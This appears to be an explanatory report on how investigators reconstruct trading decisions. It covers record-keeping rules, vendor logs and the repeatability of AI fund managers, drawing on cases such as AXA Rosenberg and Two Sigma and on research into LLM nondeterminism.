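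That employee wanted to fix the error at once. A senior official, whom the SEC (2011) later identified as the co-founder Barr Rosenberg, told staff to keep quiet and leave it alone for the time being. The firm went on telling clients that market volatility had caused their disappointing returns. In September 2009, the firm's investment committee approved a change that would correct the error, but some members didn't know about the error or the purpose of the change.

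This case suggests that recording and approving every change is not enough. The firm had a record that the proper committee formally approved the correction on a known date, but an investigator who read only that approval might have taken the change for a routine improvement. The stated reason for the change was misleading, and a reason is much harder to verify than the date or the code.

The SEC learned of the error only after its examiners had told the firm they were coming. Its investigation then depended on people as much as on documents. The SEC (2012) declined to take action against a former senior executive because he had cooperated early and given detailed information about the models and the people involved. It described the resulting cases as its first over errors in a quantitative investment model.

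Cornerstone Research, an economic consulting firm, had to work out afterward what the error had cost each client. For each month, it estimated how much extra exposure to the shared risks a portfolio might have had and how that exposure had affected its return. It multiplied that effect by an estimate of the money invested that month to get a dollar amount, which it assumed would have stayed invested in the account. For example, if the error cost a $100 million portfolio 0.2 percent in one month, the loss was $200,000. If the portfolio would then have grown by 5 percent before the error was fixed, the final loss was $210,000.

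Cornerstone estimated a total of $216,806,864 across 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios. The estimate is given to the dollar because the firm had to pay it out, and the SEC said only that the method was "not unacceptable." In principle, someone could have corrected the old code and rerun it on each month's data, but that would have required every version of the code and all of its inputs, and the corrected portfolios would have drifted further from the real ones with each trade. The settlement required the firm to hire a consultant to review, among other things, how it documented errors and kept old versions of its code.

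### The altered models at Two Sigma

Two Sigma is a New York investment firm that trades on forecasts from a large number of models. In January 2025 it settled SEC charges that it had left known weaknesses in some of them unaddressed. The firm had procedures for approving a model's code, but some important settings, called parameters, were in a database that many researchers could edit after the approval. Employees had recognized the problem by March 2019, and the SEC found that the firm waited until August 2023 to deal with it. (The SEC's order gives October 2023, so even this record has two dates for the repair.)

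The SEC accuses Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma researcher, of using that access to change at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Wu presented the models as sources of new forecasts but altered them so that they largely copied the firm's other models. Two Sigma valued new forecasts and paid Wu accordingly.

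Copied forecasts can change how much a fund buys. Suppose one model predicts that a stock will rise, and a second model that seems independent predicts the same. The fund has reason to be more confident and buy more of the stock. If the second model is a copy of the first, it has provided no new information, and the fund has taken a bigger risk than it intended.

Two Sigma began an investigation after its staff noticed that forecasts from Wu's models and others were more similar than they should have been, according to AML Intelligence, a financial crime news service. Prosecutors say Wu then changed the parameters again to hide the earlier tampering. The SEC counted the altered models and dated the changes, so some history of the parameters probably survived. A firm can't rely on such a record surviving if the people who change the parameters can also edit the record.

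The SEC's order put the harm to some clients at about $165 million, while other funds and accounts did more than $400 million better than they otherwise would have. *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud*, an article in the Manhattan local newspaper West Side Spirit, puts the gains at $470 million and reports that some of them went to funds in which Two Sigma's own employees invest. On either figure, the firm's clients and funds as a group came out ahead. Total profit alone would not have revealed the problem, so investigators had to compare each fund's results with what it would probably have earned under the approved settings.

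Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. In September 2025 the SEC sued Wu, and prosecutors announced an indictment for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that the changes helped Wu earn about $23 million in a year. Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and no court had tested them.

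Wu had given a different account in a December 2023 filing, blaming the firm's weak controls and describing unapproved changes as common practice, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). The SEC's findings against Two Sigma support the claim that its controls were weak, though that wouldn't excuse deliberate deception. If unapproved changes were common, investigators can infer little from a missing approval about whether a particular change was dishonest.

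### The orders JPMorgan didn't check

Some orders never reached JPMorgan's surveillance software. In March 2024 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined the bank $250 million for gaps in its coverage of at least 30 trading venues and for failing to monitor billions of instances of trading activity. The Federal Reserve fined it about $98 million the same month, and the CFTC fined it another $200 million in May.

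The trading venues kept their own records of the orders. But someone searching JPMorgan's surveillance system for suspicious orders on one of those venues could have found none and concluded that nothing improper had happened. JPMorgan had to go back through years of trading to review the missing data. It said the review found no misconduct by employees and no harm to clients or the market.

A firm can catch this kind of gap by reconciling its surveillance system with the venues' records, as RTS 6 requires for trading logs. If an exchange's records show that a bank sent it 10 million order messages in a day and the surveillance system contains 7 million, something is wrong even if all 7 million look normal. The comparison has to start with a list of every venue where the bank trades, because any venue left off the list would also be left out of the count. Citigroup's filter caused a similar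 problem on a smaller scale. The monitoring team received eight alerts and had no obvious reason to suspect that there should have been 234.

A fund could have this problem with an AI manager that uses several outside services. If the fund logs the manager's calls to its news provider and its broker but forgets to log calls to a newly added research tool, the log will look complete, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the manager never received the research.

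### Why it helped that the software was repeatable

Most of the software in these cases did the same thing every time it received the same inputs. Anyone with Power Peg's code could therefore work out that it would never stop, and multiplying the price of −1 that Citigroup's software had used by 58 million gives the number on the trader's screen. The AXA Rosenberg employee who compared two versions of the risk model could be confident that an unexpected difference in their results came from the code, not from chance.

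Repeatability was mainly useful after the failures, when investigators already knew that something had gone wrong and had the code to examine. It didn't help the firms find the faults early. Knight Capital's Power Peg code had been broken for seven years before it ran again, and AXA Rosenberg's error lasted more than two years. Both firms could have found the problem with the right test but didn't run one.

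An AI manager that uses sampling would make even the later investigation harder. At Knight, one server out of eight behaved differently, which pointed to a difference in the code. Suppose instead that eight copies of an AI manager receive identical information, and seven hold a stock while one sells. All eight could be the same version, and if that version sells in one run out of eight on average, the fund should expect one sale.

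Comparing an old prompt with a new one has the same problem. If the old prompt leads to a sale in 40 percent of runs and the new one in 60 percent, one run of each will give the same result nearly half the time, and about one time in six the old prompt will lead to a sale and the new one to a hold. Investigators would have to run both many times to learn that the new prompt had made a sale more likely, and they still couldn't be sure that it had caused the sale they were investigating.

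## Do record-keeping rules reach the code, the model and its inputs?

Investigators could trace the fault at Knight Capital back to 2003 because the history of its code had survived. No US rule specifically requires trading firms to keep their code, or an AI model's weights, prompts and inputs. Regulators can subpoena this material, but that doesn't help if the firm has deleted it.

### The attempt to open trading code to inspection

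In December 2015 the CFTC, the US futures regulator, proposed a rule called Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It would have required the firms it covered to keep all the code they used in live trading and a record of who made each material change, when and why. CFTC staff could have asked to see the code, as they could any other business record, without a subpoena or a vote by the commissioners.

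Some firms thought they would have to send all their code to a government database. The CFTC said in its revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), that it had never wanted this. It wanted firms to preserve the code so that staff could inspect it after an event such as a market disruption.

The CFTC's revised proposal would have required firms to keep source code, records of changes to it, and logs of the trading system's activity, all for five years. Staff would have needed the commissioners' approval to see any of these. They could have sought a subpoena, normally in an enforcement case, or a "special call", which would have let them study unusual trading without opening an investigation. The CFTC also limited the rule to firms with large trading volumes, about 120 by its estimate, according to a legal summary on FindKnowDo (2016).

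Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued that without the code, regulators faced "the impossible task of reconstructing manipulative algorithms from market data alone." This slightly overstates the problem, because prosecutors also had Navinder Sarao's emails to his programmers. Without those emails, they would have needed the code much more.

The legal news site JD Supra reported that the CFTC's chairman, Timothy Massad, saw the special call as giving the agency the same tools it already had for traders who didn't use algorithms. The comparison seems fair, because investigators can look at a human trader's notes and messages, and the nearest equivalent for an algorithm is its code and logs.

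One of the three commissioners voted against the revised proposal. Giancarlo (2016) pointed out in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* that the CFTC could already subpoena source code. A firm that receives a subpoena can challenge its scope and timing, or claim legal privilege, before handing anything over. Giancarlo argued that the proposal's special call would take away that chance, and that nothing in the rule would stop market oversight staff from passing the code to their enforcement colleagues. A special call wouldn't be faster either, because both methods required a vote.

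The CFTC replied that subpoenas are for suspected violations, while staff may also need to examine code after an unusual event when they don't suspect anyone. That is a real difference, but the agency could probably have allowed for it and still given firms a right to object.

Firms also feared theft, because a trading algorithm loses much of its value once rivals know how it works. Giancarlo listed recent security breaches at government agencies, including one that exposed 21.5 million personnel records. The CFTC suggested that its staff could inspect code at a firm's offices or on computers with no network connection, but Giancarlo objected that the rule didn't require these precautions. Walt Lukken, head of the futures industry's trade association, said source code deserved the same legal protection as other intellectual property, according to Mondaq's *FIA Rejects CFTC Proposal on Access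 to Source Code*.

Several other commenters doubted that the code would be much use, saying that regulators wouldn't understand it or that code alone couldn't explain an odd trade. At a public meeting in June 2016, participants suggested that log files might show whether market data, a changed setting or a particular piece of code had set off the trading. The CFTC added log files to the proposal for this reason.

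An investigator would need the logs even more for an AI capital manager, because the ordinary code around the model might do little more than send it the day's news and holdings and pass its order to the broker. The CFTC's definition of source code included scripts, configuration files and parameters, so it would probably have covered the prompt and arguably the model's weights. It's less clear whether it would have covered the notes the manager wrote to itself. The rule also required firms to keep only the logs they already produced in the ordinary course of business, so it would not have required a firm to start logging.

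The CFTC withdrew both versions of Regulation AT by three votes to two. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the majority said it would not pursue proposals to make firms disclose source code without a subpoena. Much of the argument had been about who could look at the code, and two hedge fund trade groups, MFA and AIMA, had supported a duty to preserve it. But the withdrawal dropped the preservation requirement along with the special call. Dan Berkovitz, who voted against the withdrawal, complained that the notice treated Regulation AT as if it contained nothing of value.

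The replacement, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), applies to exchanges. They must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, put all electronic orders through risk controls, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. None of these requirements makes a trading firm keep its code. Rostin Behnam, the other commissioner who opposed the withdrawal, noted that the proposed principles were three sentences long, while the text of Regulation AT filled more than six pages.

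### What brokers and advisers already have to keep

US brokers must preserve many other records. SEC Rule 17a-4 sets how long they must keep them and covers about 3,300 firms, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Broker Record Rules Amid Fewer Firms* (2025). Ren and colleagues explain that since January 2023, brokers that keep these records electronically have been able to choose between write-once storage and ordinary storage with an audit trail. Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a record, while the audit trail lets brokers recreate the original if someone changes or deletes it.

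Suppose the broker in the invented sale records the parent order as 2,000,000 shares, and an employee later tries to change the figure to 1,500,000. Write-once storage would block the change, so the employee would have to add a correction next to the original entry. With the audit trail, the file might now show 1,500,000, but the broker would have to be able to recover the first figure. In either case, an investigator could find the original entry. But that entry might be wrong, and the rule doesn't cover information that the broker never had to record.

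Investment advisers, which manage money for clients, have their own books-and-records rule, Rule 204-2. Those registered with the SEC must keep certain records for at least five years, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Advisers Hoarding Records for Five More Years* (2026). These include a memorandum of each order identifying the person at the adviser who recommended the trade and the person who placed it. If an AI manager did both, the adviser would have to decide whose name to enter. The memorandum wouldn't have to include the model's inputs or which version was running.

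Which record-keeping rules apply also depends on who runs the AI manager. An SEC-registered adviser running it for clients would have to follow Rule 204-2. A state pension fund running it for itself generally isn't subject to the adviser rules, so an investigator could rely on Rule 17a-4 for the broker's records, but neither rule would cover the fund's records.

### Are prompts and outputs business records?

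Rule 17a-4 doesn't settle whether brokers must keep an agent's prompts, its reasoning, the documents it retrieved or the changes to its memory. By August 2026 neither the SEC nor FINRA, the brokers' regulator, had set retention rules specifically for AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). The article covers a panel of lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers, who said existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work.

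This principle of treating AI managers like human ones works well for orders, since an order is the same kind of record whether a person or an AI places it. It's less helpful for inputs. US rules have never required human portfolio managers to record everything they read before a trade, so applying the same rules to an AI manager wouldn't preserve its inputs either. The fund could log them fairly easily, but that is an argument for a new requirement.

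Lawyers disagree more about how to apply the principle than about the principle itself. In *AI compliance*, a discussion between Reed Smith lawyers and a guest from the archiving company Smarsh, Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) said that whether the rules apply depends on how the AI is used. Craparo suggested that an AI output may be a record if it is evidence of a firm's compliance process, while a draft that someone edits and saves elsewhere may not be. On that view, an automated check that the order in the invented sale was within the manager's authority would probably be a record. The manager's first proposal, to sell 3,000,000 shares, might count only as a draft. An investigator would want both, because the proposal shows what the manager would have done if a member of staff hadn't objected.

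Brokers must also keep many business communications, even when they aren't final. The manager's proposal to sell 3,000,000 shares was only a draft, but it might qualify if it was a message to an employee. FINRA has said that conversations between AI chatbots and the public are communications. It's less clear whether an employee's prompt to an internal system is a communication or something more like a web search, and even less clear how to classify a message from one agent to another.

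Diana said most financial firms are probably taking more risk than usual because their legal and compliance staff don't want to obstruct the use of AI. Some firms keep employees' chats with Microsoft's Copilot in Microsoft's system for longer than they normally would, without moving them to a write-once archive. This is much better than deleting them, though an investigator would be less sure that nobody had altered them.

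Many firms want to keep fewer records. SIFMA's *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today's Communications Practices* calls on the SEC to narrow retention duties for brokers and advisers, arguing that the current rules are costly and discourage firms from adopting secure modern technology. Storage is probably a minor cost for an AI manager that reads and writes mostly text. A firm may worry more about having to search the records later, protect the private information in them, and hand them to an opponent in a lawsuit.

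The SEC had two record-keeping proposals on its agenda for October 2026, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). One was meant to clarify or remove the phrase "business as such", which helps determine what communications a broker must keep. Depending on the wording, the change could bring prompts clearly within the rule or leave most of them out.

### Laws and guidance on AI

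Several newer texts deal with AI directly, but none closes the gap for a fund that trades through a broker.

| Text | Who it applies to | How it treats AI | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Requires automatic logs | Adopted in 2024, applied in phases |
| SR 26-2, US | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Excludes generative and agentic AI | Issued in April 2026 |
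| SS1/23, UK | Banks | Covers AI models that inform business decisions | In force since May 2024, amended in April 2026 |
| E-23, Canada | Banks, insurers and other federally regulated institutions | Explicitly covers AI and machine learning | Takes effect in May 2027 |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | US brokers | Discusses AI agents and their risks | Published in December 2025 |

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 requires providers to keep those logs for at least six months. These rules do not cover trading systems, because the only financial uses on the Act's high-risk list are judging people's creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance.

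The Act as adopted applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses on that list. Even if lawmakers added trading to the list, six months would be a short time to keep logs for a market investigation, since US authorities charged Sarao almost five years after the crash. Financial institutions would keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires, so they might keep them longer.

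US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2 on April 17, 2026. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software. If a bank had made the invented sale, the guidance would cover a statistical model that estimated how far the price might fall, but not the AI manager that chose to sell, and probably not the program that sent an order every 58.5 seconds.

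Banks still have to manage the risks of agents. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the footnote to mean that the general expectations for banks still apply. The supervisors also plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned. The exclusion may matter less to investigators than it seems to, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers.

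Under the British and Canadian texts, firms should rate the risk of each model and review the riskier ones more closely. Ren and colleagues point out that an AI agent's rating can quickly become outdated, because a new prompt or tool can change what the agent does. A bank might approve an agent to suggest small adjustments to a portfolio and later find it selling millions of shares. To keep the rating current, the bank would need to record which tools the agent used, what data it read, how large its orders were and how often staff overrode it. These logs would also help an investigator. But neither text prescribes a format for an agent's records or explains how an examiner should test the agent's account of its own decisions.

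In its report, FINRA warns brokers about agents that act beyond their user's authority or intent, and expects testing, monitoring and human oversight. A broker that kept no record of what an agent did would find it hard to prove it had monitored the agent. That gives brokers a reason to keep logs, but the report isn't a new retention rule and doesn't apply to their customers.

### What the model's vendor holds

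A fund that rents its model from an AI company can log the prompt it sent, the data it supplied, the answer it received and the order that followed. Other useful records may exist only on the vendor's computers.

| Record the vendor may hold | What it could tell an investigator | What the fund's contract would need to secure |
|---|---|---|
| Serving logs, which record how the vendor's computers handled each request | Which version answered, when and with what settings | A reference number in every answer, and retention for as long as the fund keeps its own records |
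| Full reasoning text | What the model wrote before its answer, if the fund received only a summary | Storage of the full text, and access for investigators |
| Added instructions and filters | Whether the vendor added to the fund's prompt or blocked part of the answer | A dated copy of each version |
| Old weights | With the other records, whether the same version would sell again | Notice before any change, and continued access to old versions for replay |

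Suppose the vendor updates the model on Tuesday night without telling the fund, and the manager sells the shares on Wednesday. The fund's log might show the same model name, prompt and settings on both days. An investigator who relied on it would conclude that the same version had been running all week. Only the vendor's logs would show that the model had changed.

A vendor has reasons to refuse some of these terms. Its model's weights may be its most valuable asset, and competitors could use the full reasoning text to train models that imitate its own. It would also have to store sensitive data for years if retention periods are long. The Federal Reserve accepts in its guidance that banks may not get the code, data or methodology behind a vendor's model, while ESMA expects European firms to secure access to records by contract.

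The CFTC ran into the same problem with Regulation AT. Many trading firms used software whose suppliers wouldn't show them the code, and AIMA warned that suppliers would stop serving these firms if a rule forced disclosure. Under the revised proposal, a firm could have met some of its testing duties by getting a certificate from its supplier, checking its accuracy, and getting a new one after each material change. But the firm would still have been responsible for producing the code. Giancarlo called this unworkable because the firm has no control over its supplier's code.

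The CFTC had a good reason to keep the firm responsible, because a firm could otherwise avoid producing its code by renting its software. But a small fund can't make a large AI company keep logs for five years. If the duty fell only on the fund, it might have to choose between breaking the rule and doing without the model. A rule that also applied to vendors whose models make trading decisions would probably work better, though some vendors might respond by forbidding that use.

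A certificate would be a poor substitute for the vendor's logs in any case, because vendors can be wrong about their own models. Ren and colleagues describe tests of models released in 2026 whose knowledge of events ended three to six months before the dates their vendors had stated. A vendor could make a similar mistake about when it changed a model.

The CFTC's idea of inspecting code on a firm's own premises might be a workable compromise for model weights. The vendor could keep the old version of the model and run it on its own computers while an outside examiner watched, so the weights would never leave its premises. The examiner would need a way to confirm that the vendor was running the right version. To avoid depending on a vendor, a fund could run a model with downloadable weights itself and keep a copy of every version it used.

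A US regulator could subpoena the vendor directly, but if the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days and the investigation begins in the third month, the logs will already be gone. A contract could let the fund tell the vendor to preserve everything connected with a decision as soon as anyone questions it, but the fund would still have to notice the problem within those 30 days.

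## Would an AI model make the same decision if it were run again?

An AI manager that rents its model from a vendor would probably repeat most of its decisions, but not reliably, and its research and wording would often differ. A fund that runs its own model can get exactly the same output each time if it keeps the same weights, software and type of chip, though the model will run somewhat more slowly.

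### How conventional trading systems replay their history

Engineers have long designed trading systems that can replay everything they have done. In event sourcing, a system stores every change as an event, in order, and can rebuild its current state by replaying the events. *Event Sourcing* (2005), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, points out that accounts already work much like this. If an account starts empty and the log contains a deposit of $100 and then a withdrawal of $30, the balance must be $70. Stopping the replay after the deposit gives the earlier balance of $100.

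LMAX, a London trading exchange, used this design. According to *The LMAX Architecture*, the exchange could recreate the state of its main trading program at any time by replaying the stored inputs. Replaying from the first event would have taken too long, so LMAX also saved snapshots to start from. Its co-founder Martin Thompson explains in *Evolution of Financial Exchange Architectures* that ordered inputs and deterministic execution give the same state and outputs. A deterministic program always produces the same output from the same input and starting state.

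Replay takes more care when a system exchanges data with the outside world. If a program looked up an exchange rate on December 5, a replay on December 20 must use the December 5 rate. One solution is for the system to store every reply it gets from outside and reuse it during replay. The system also has to block outgoing messages during replay, or replaying the invented sale could send the broker another instruction to sell 2,000,000 shares.

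A fund could fit an AI manager into such a system by logging the model's answers as it would log replies from any outside source. The replay would then rebuild the fund's holdings, the manager's notes and every order. But it would copy each decision from the log, so it couldn't show whether the model would make that decision again.

### Why a language model's answer can change

Sampling is the most obvious reason a model might make a different decision when run again. Suppose a model gives "sell" a probability of 60 percent and "hold" 40 percent. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses "sell" if the number is below 0.6. A fund can make these draws repeatable by saving the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. It can also set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice, to zero. The model then always picks the most probable word.

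An AI model can give different answers to the same prompt even when its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 different versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

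The cause was rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00 and four copies of 0.004 to get the score for "sell".

- If it starts with 1.00, each addition gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00. The final score is 1.00.
- If it adds the four small numbers first, it gets 0.016. Adding 1.00 gives 1.016, which rounds to 1.02.

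If the score for "hold" is 1.01, the manager holds in one case and sells in the other. Real chips usually keep more digits while adding, so the differences are much smaller and matter only when two words have almost equal scores.

The order of addition changes because a server handles several customers' requests together, in batches of varying size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers. When the batch is small, two parts of the chip each add two of the numbers and then combine the results, so that neither part sits idle. When the batch is larger, one part adds all four numbers in order while the other works on another request. The answer the fund receives can therefore depend on how busy the vendor's computers were.

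Thinking Machines Lab found that running the same batch of requests again gives the same result, so in ordinary use this variation doesn't come from the chip's many parts finishing in an unpredictable order, as people often assume. A fund could in principle predict the variation, but it would have to know which other requests the server was handling at the time, and a vendor is unlikely to log that, let alone disclose it.

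A language model generates each word from the text before it, so one changed word can alter everything that follows. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but hardly at all after the first difference. An AI manager that writes several pages of analysis before deciding probably has more chances to diverge between runs than one that answers with a single word.

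Tools add another source of variation. A news search run at 10:15 may return different articles if it is repeated at 10:16, and certainly will a year later. If the manager's wording changes early in a run, it may also search for something else and base its decision on different information.

A vendor's unannounced update can also change the answer without retraining the model, for example by storing the same weights in a different number format to save memory. In *HindsightBench*, a test of whether models use knowledge of later events, Jia (2026) found that one of the main measurements changed noticeably when the same weights ran in a more precise format. A much more compressed format made little difference, so it's hard to predict which technical changes matter.

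### What exact repeatability costs

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by making the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a method called batch-invariant computation. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally and 55 seconds with the new method, or 42 seconds after the researchers improved one part of it. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported cutting the slowdown to about 34 percent in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

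The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant computation cut a server's output by up to 74 percent. Gond and colleagues tested a batch of 11 requests in which only one needed a repeatable answer. SGLang had to run the whole batch in the slower mode, and output fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415. A vendor would have little reason to slow down other customers' requests to support one fund's audit trail.

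Gond and colleagues therefore let the server generate text at full speed and recheck it in fixed-size groups only for customers who need it. If a recheck produces a different word, the server goes back to that point and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then fill every batch with dummy entries so that its size never changes. Their method produced 15 to 324 percent more text in the same time than batch-invariant computation. With either approach, a vendor might be willing to sell repeatable answers as an extra service.

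A fund that relied on a deterministic mode would still have to test it. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM. Most setups gave matching results in every test with a small Llama model, but all four had mismatches in every kind of test with a small Gemma model, and in the worst cases none of 90 comparisons matched. The researchers counted even tiny differences in a model's scores as mismatches, so many of these wouldn't have changed a word of the output. The researchers' own system, also called Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved mathematically that its design should give this result. It produced text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than either program's ordinary mode.

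None of this makes answers repeatable after the hardware or software changes. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee excludes changes to the chips, the software version, the number format and the way work is divided among chips. A fund that wanted to reproduce the hypothetical sale exactly in five years would have to keep the software as well as the weights, and find the same kind of chip.

Repeating a decision exactly doesn't show how close it was. Suppose an AI fund manager would sell with 55 out of 100 possible random seeds. If the fund saved a seed that led to a sale, every exact rerun will produce a sale, and the decision will look more certain than it was. A reviewer can use the saved seed to check that the log is accurate, but needs to run the model with many different seeds to estimate how likely the sale was.

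### Three ways to replay a decision

Reviewers can hold different parts of a decision fixed, depending on what they want to find out.

| Method | What the reviewer keeps from the original | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Live rerun | Model, prompt and settings | What the manager would do with the information its tools return now |
| Replay with frozen tool responses | The same, plus the replies the tools gave that day | How often the manager would make the same decision on that day's information |
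| Recomputing probabilities | The same, plus the text the model wrote | Whether a particular model version is likely to have written that text |

Rerunning the hypothetical sale decision with live search results could mislead a reviewer. If the supplier's trouble turned out to be a false alarm, a search today would return the correction, and the manager might hold instead of selling. That wouldn't mean the original sale was unreasonable or that the model had changed.

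*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) points out that freezing the tools' replies solves this problem but creates another. The manager may ask a question it didn't ask the first time. If it first searched for news about the supplier and now searches for news about the chief executive, the log won't contain a reply. The reviewer could stop the run, return an error or search an archive that ends on the day of the sale. Each choice could affect the decision, so the reviewer should choose a rule before starting. The reviewer also has to restore the manager's notes to their original state before each run, or the second replay will include notes from the first.

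A reviewer can avoid both problems by recomputing probabilities instead of generating new text. The reviewer gives the model the original inputs and the logged answer, then looks up the probability the model assigns to each token given the text before it. Qin and colleagues did something similar in one of their tests, feeding a finished answer into a separate copy of the model and comparing its scores at each token. This also takes less compute than generating the answer again, because the model can check a whole passage at once but has to write it one token at a time. Gond and colleagues say checking is typically 10 to 100 times as efficient.

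Recomputing the probability of a logged answer could help detect a silent update. Suppose the answer is 100 tokens long. The version the fund approved gives each token a probability of 90 percent, and the vendor's newer version gives each one 80 percent. Both versions would be unlikely to write exactly that answer, but the approved version would be about 130,000 times as likely to write it, because (0.9 ÷ 0.8)^100 is about 130,000. Real probabilities vary from token to token, but the same comparison works. It requires access to both versions, or to probabilities the fund logged at the time.

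This method is much worse at showing how likely the sale was. If the model had already written two pages about the supplier's problems, the probability that it would then write "sell" could be 99 percent. But it might write such a pessimistic analysis in only 40 percent of runs. To find out how often it does, a reviewer has to rerun the model from the beginning.

### How often financial agents repeat themselves

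Khatchadourian, a researcher at IBM, measured repeatability on two invented office tasks. In one, agents decided whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate a suspicious transaction. In the other, which he calls DataOps, they decided how to handle an error in financial data. He analyzed 2,957 runs across 12 combinations of model and task. He ran each case eight times on models he hosted locally and three times on models from outside vendors.

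The main measure is unanimity, the share of cases in which every run gave the same result. For N cases, it is

U = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N) ÷ N,

where each u is 1 if all the runs of that case match and 0 if even one differs. Khatchadourian calculates it separately for the final decision, for the set of tools the agent used, and for the exact sequence of tools.

| Setup | Runs per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same sequence of tools |
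|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, transactions | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, transactions | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, transactions | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, DataOps | 8 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DataOps | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4, DataOps | 3 | 64% | 36% | 20% |

On the DataOps task, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision every time in 42 of 50 cases, but used the same sequence of tools in only 13. Some of these differences, such as doing two independent lookups in a different order, don't matter, but others might. For example, a reviewer who compared only the decisions would have missed a difference in how Sonnet handled a trade recorded with a negative price. It decided to quarantine the record all three times, but according to the log, it referred the problem to a person only once.

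Using the same tools doesn't guarantee the same decision. In three of the transaction cases, GPT-OSS called the same tools in the same order in all eight runs but reached different conclusions.

More runs tend to lower these scores. If an agent chooses one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, three runs will all agree about 73 percent of the time, but eight runs will all agree only about 43 percent of the time. Sonnet would therefore probably have scored lower with eight runs, and the gap between it and the smaller Qwen model is probably wider than it appears. This doesn't make Qwen the better model, because an agent that always gives the same wrong answer also has perfect unanimity.

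Khatchadourian's records also had problems that would worry an auditor. The logs gave a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the software had never sent that setting, so the models ran at the vendor's default. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in an agent's answer, it filled in a standard one without recording that it had, which may have raised or lowered some of the scores. When the decisions differed, the software also rewrote the logs and left out what the tools had returned. An outside reviewer could not have noticed some of these errors from the logs alone.

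The figures in the table come from the current version of the study, but some papers still quote figures from earlier versions. Those versions included a third task, involving portfolios, which Khatchadourian dropped because its totals and labels were inconsistent. He also removed a correlation, projections of how agents would perform under stress, and an untested rule for choosing the number of runs.

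A later study, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), ran each of two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, through 100 cases three times on July 23, 2026. This time the logs also included the agents' requests to each tool and the results returned. Of the 600 runs, 570 belonged to cases with complete enough records to compare.

| | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
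| Same sequence of tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Same sequence, requests and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

These percentages are higher than the earlier ones partly because they measure the share of runs that gave the most common result, rather than the share of cases in which every run agreed. If two runs out of three agree, a case scores 67 percent on this measure but zero for unanimity. Sonnet 5's 94.2 percent implies that its runs were unanimous on between 83 and 91 percent of cases. Sonnet 4's runs were unanimous on 82 and 84 percent of cases in its two tasks, so the newer model may not have been much more consistent.

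The fuller logs showed differences between runs that a list of tools would not. In one case, Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order in all three runs. But in the first run it worded one search differently and found nothing, while the other two runs found a record of 50 similar cases. All three runs reached the same decision, but in a closer case the missing record could have changed it.

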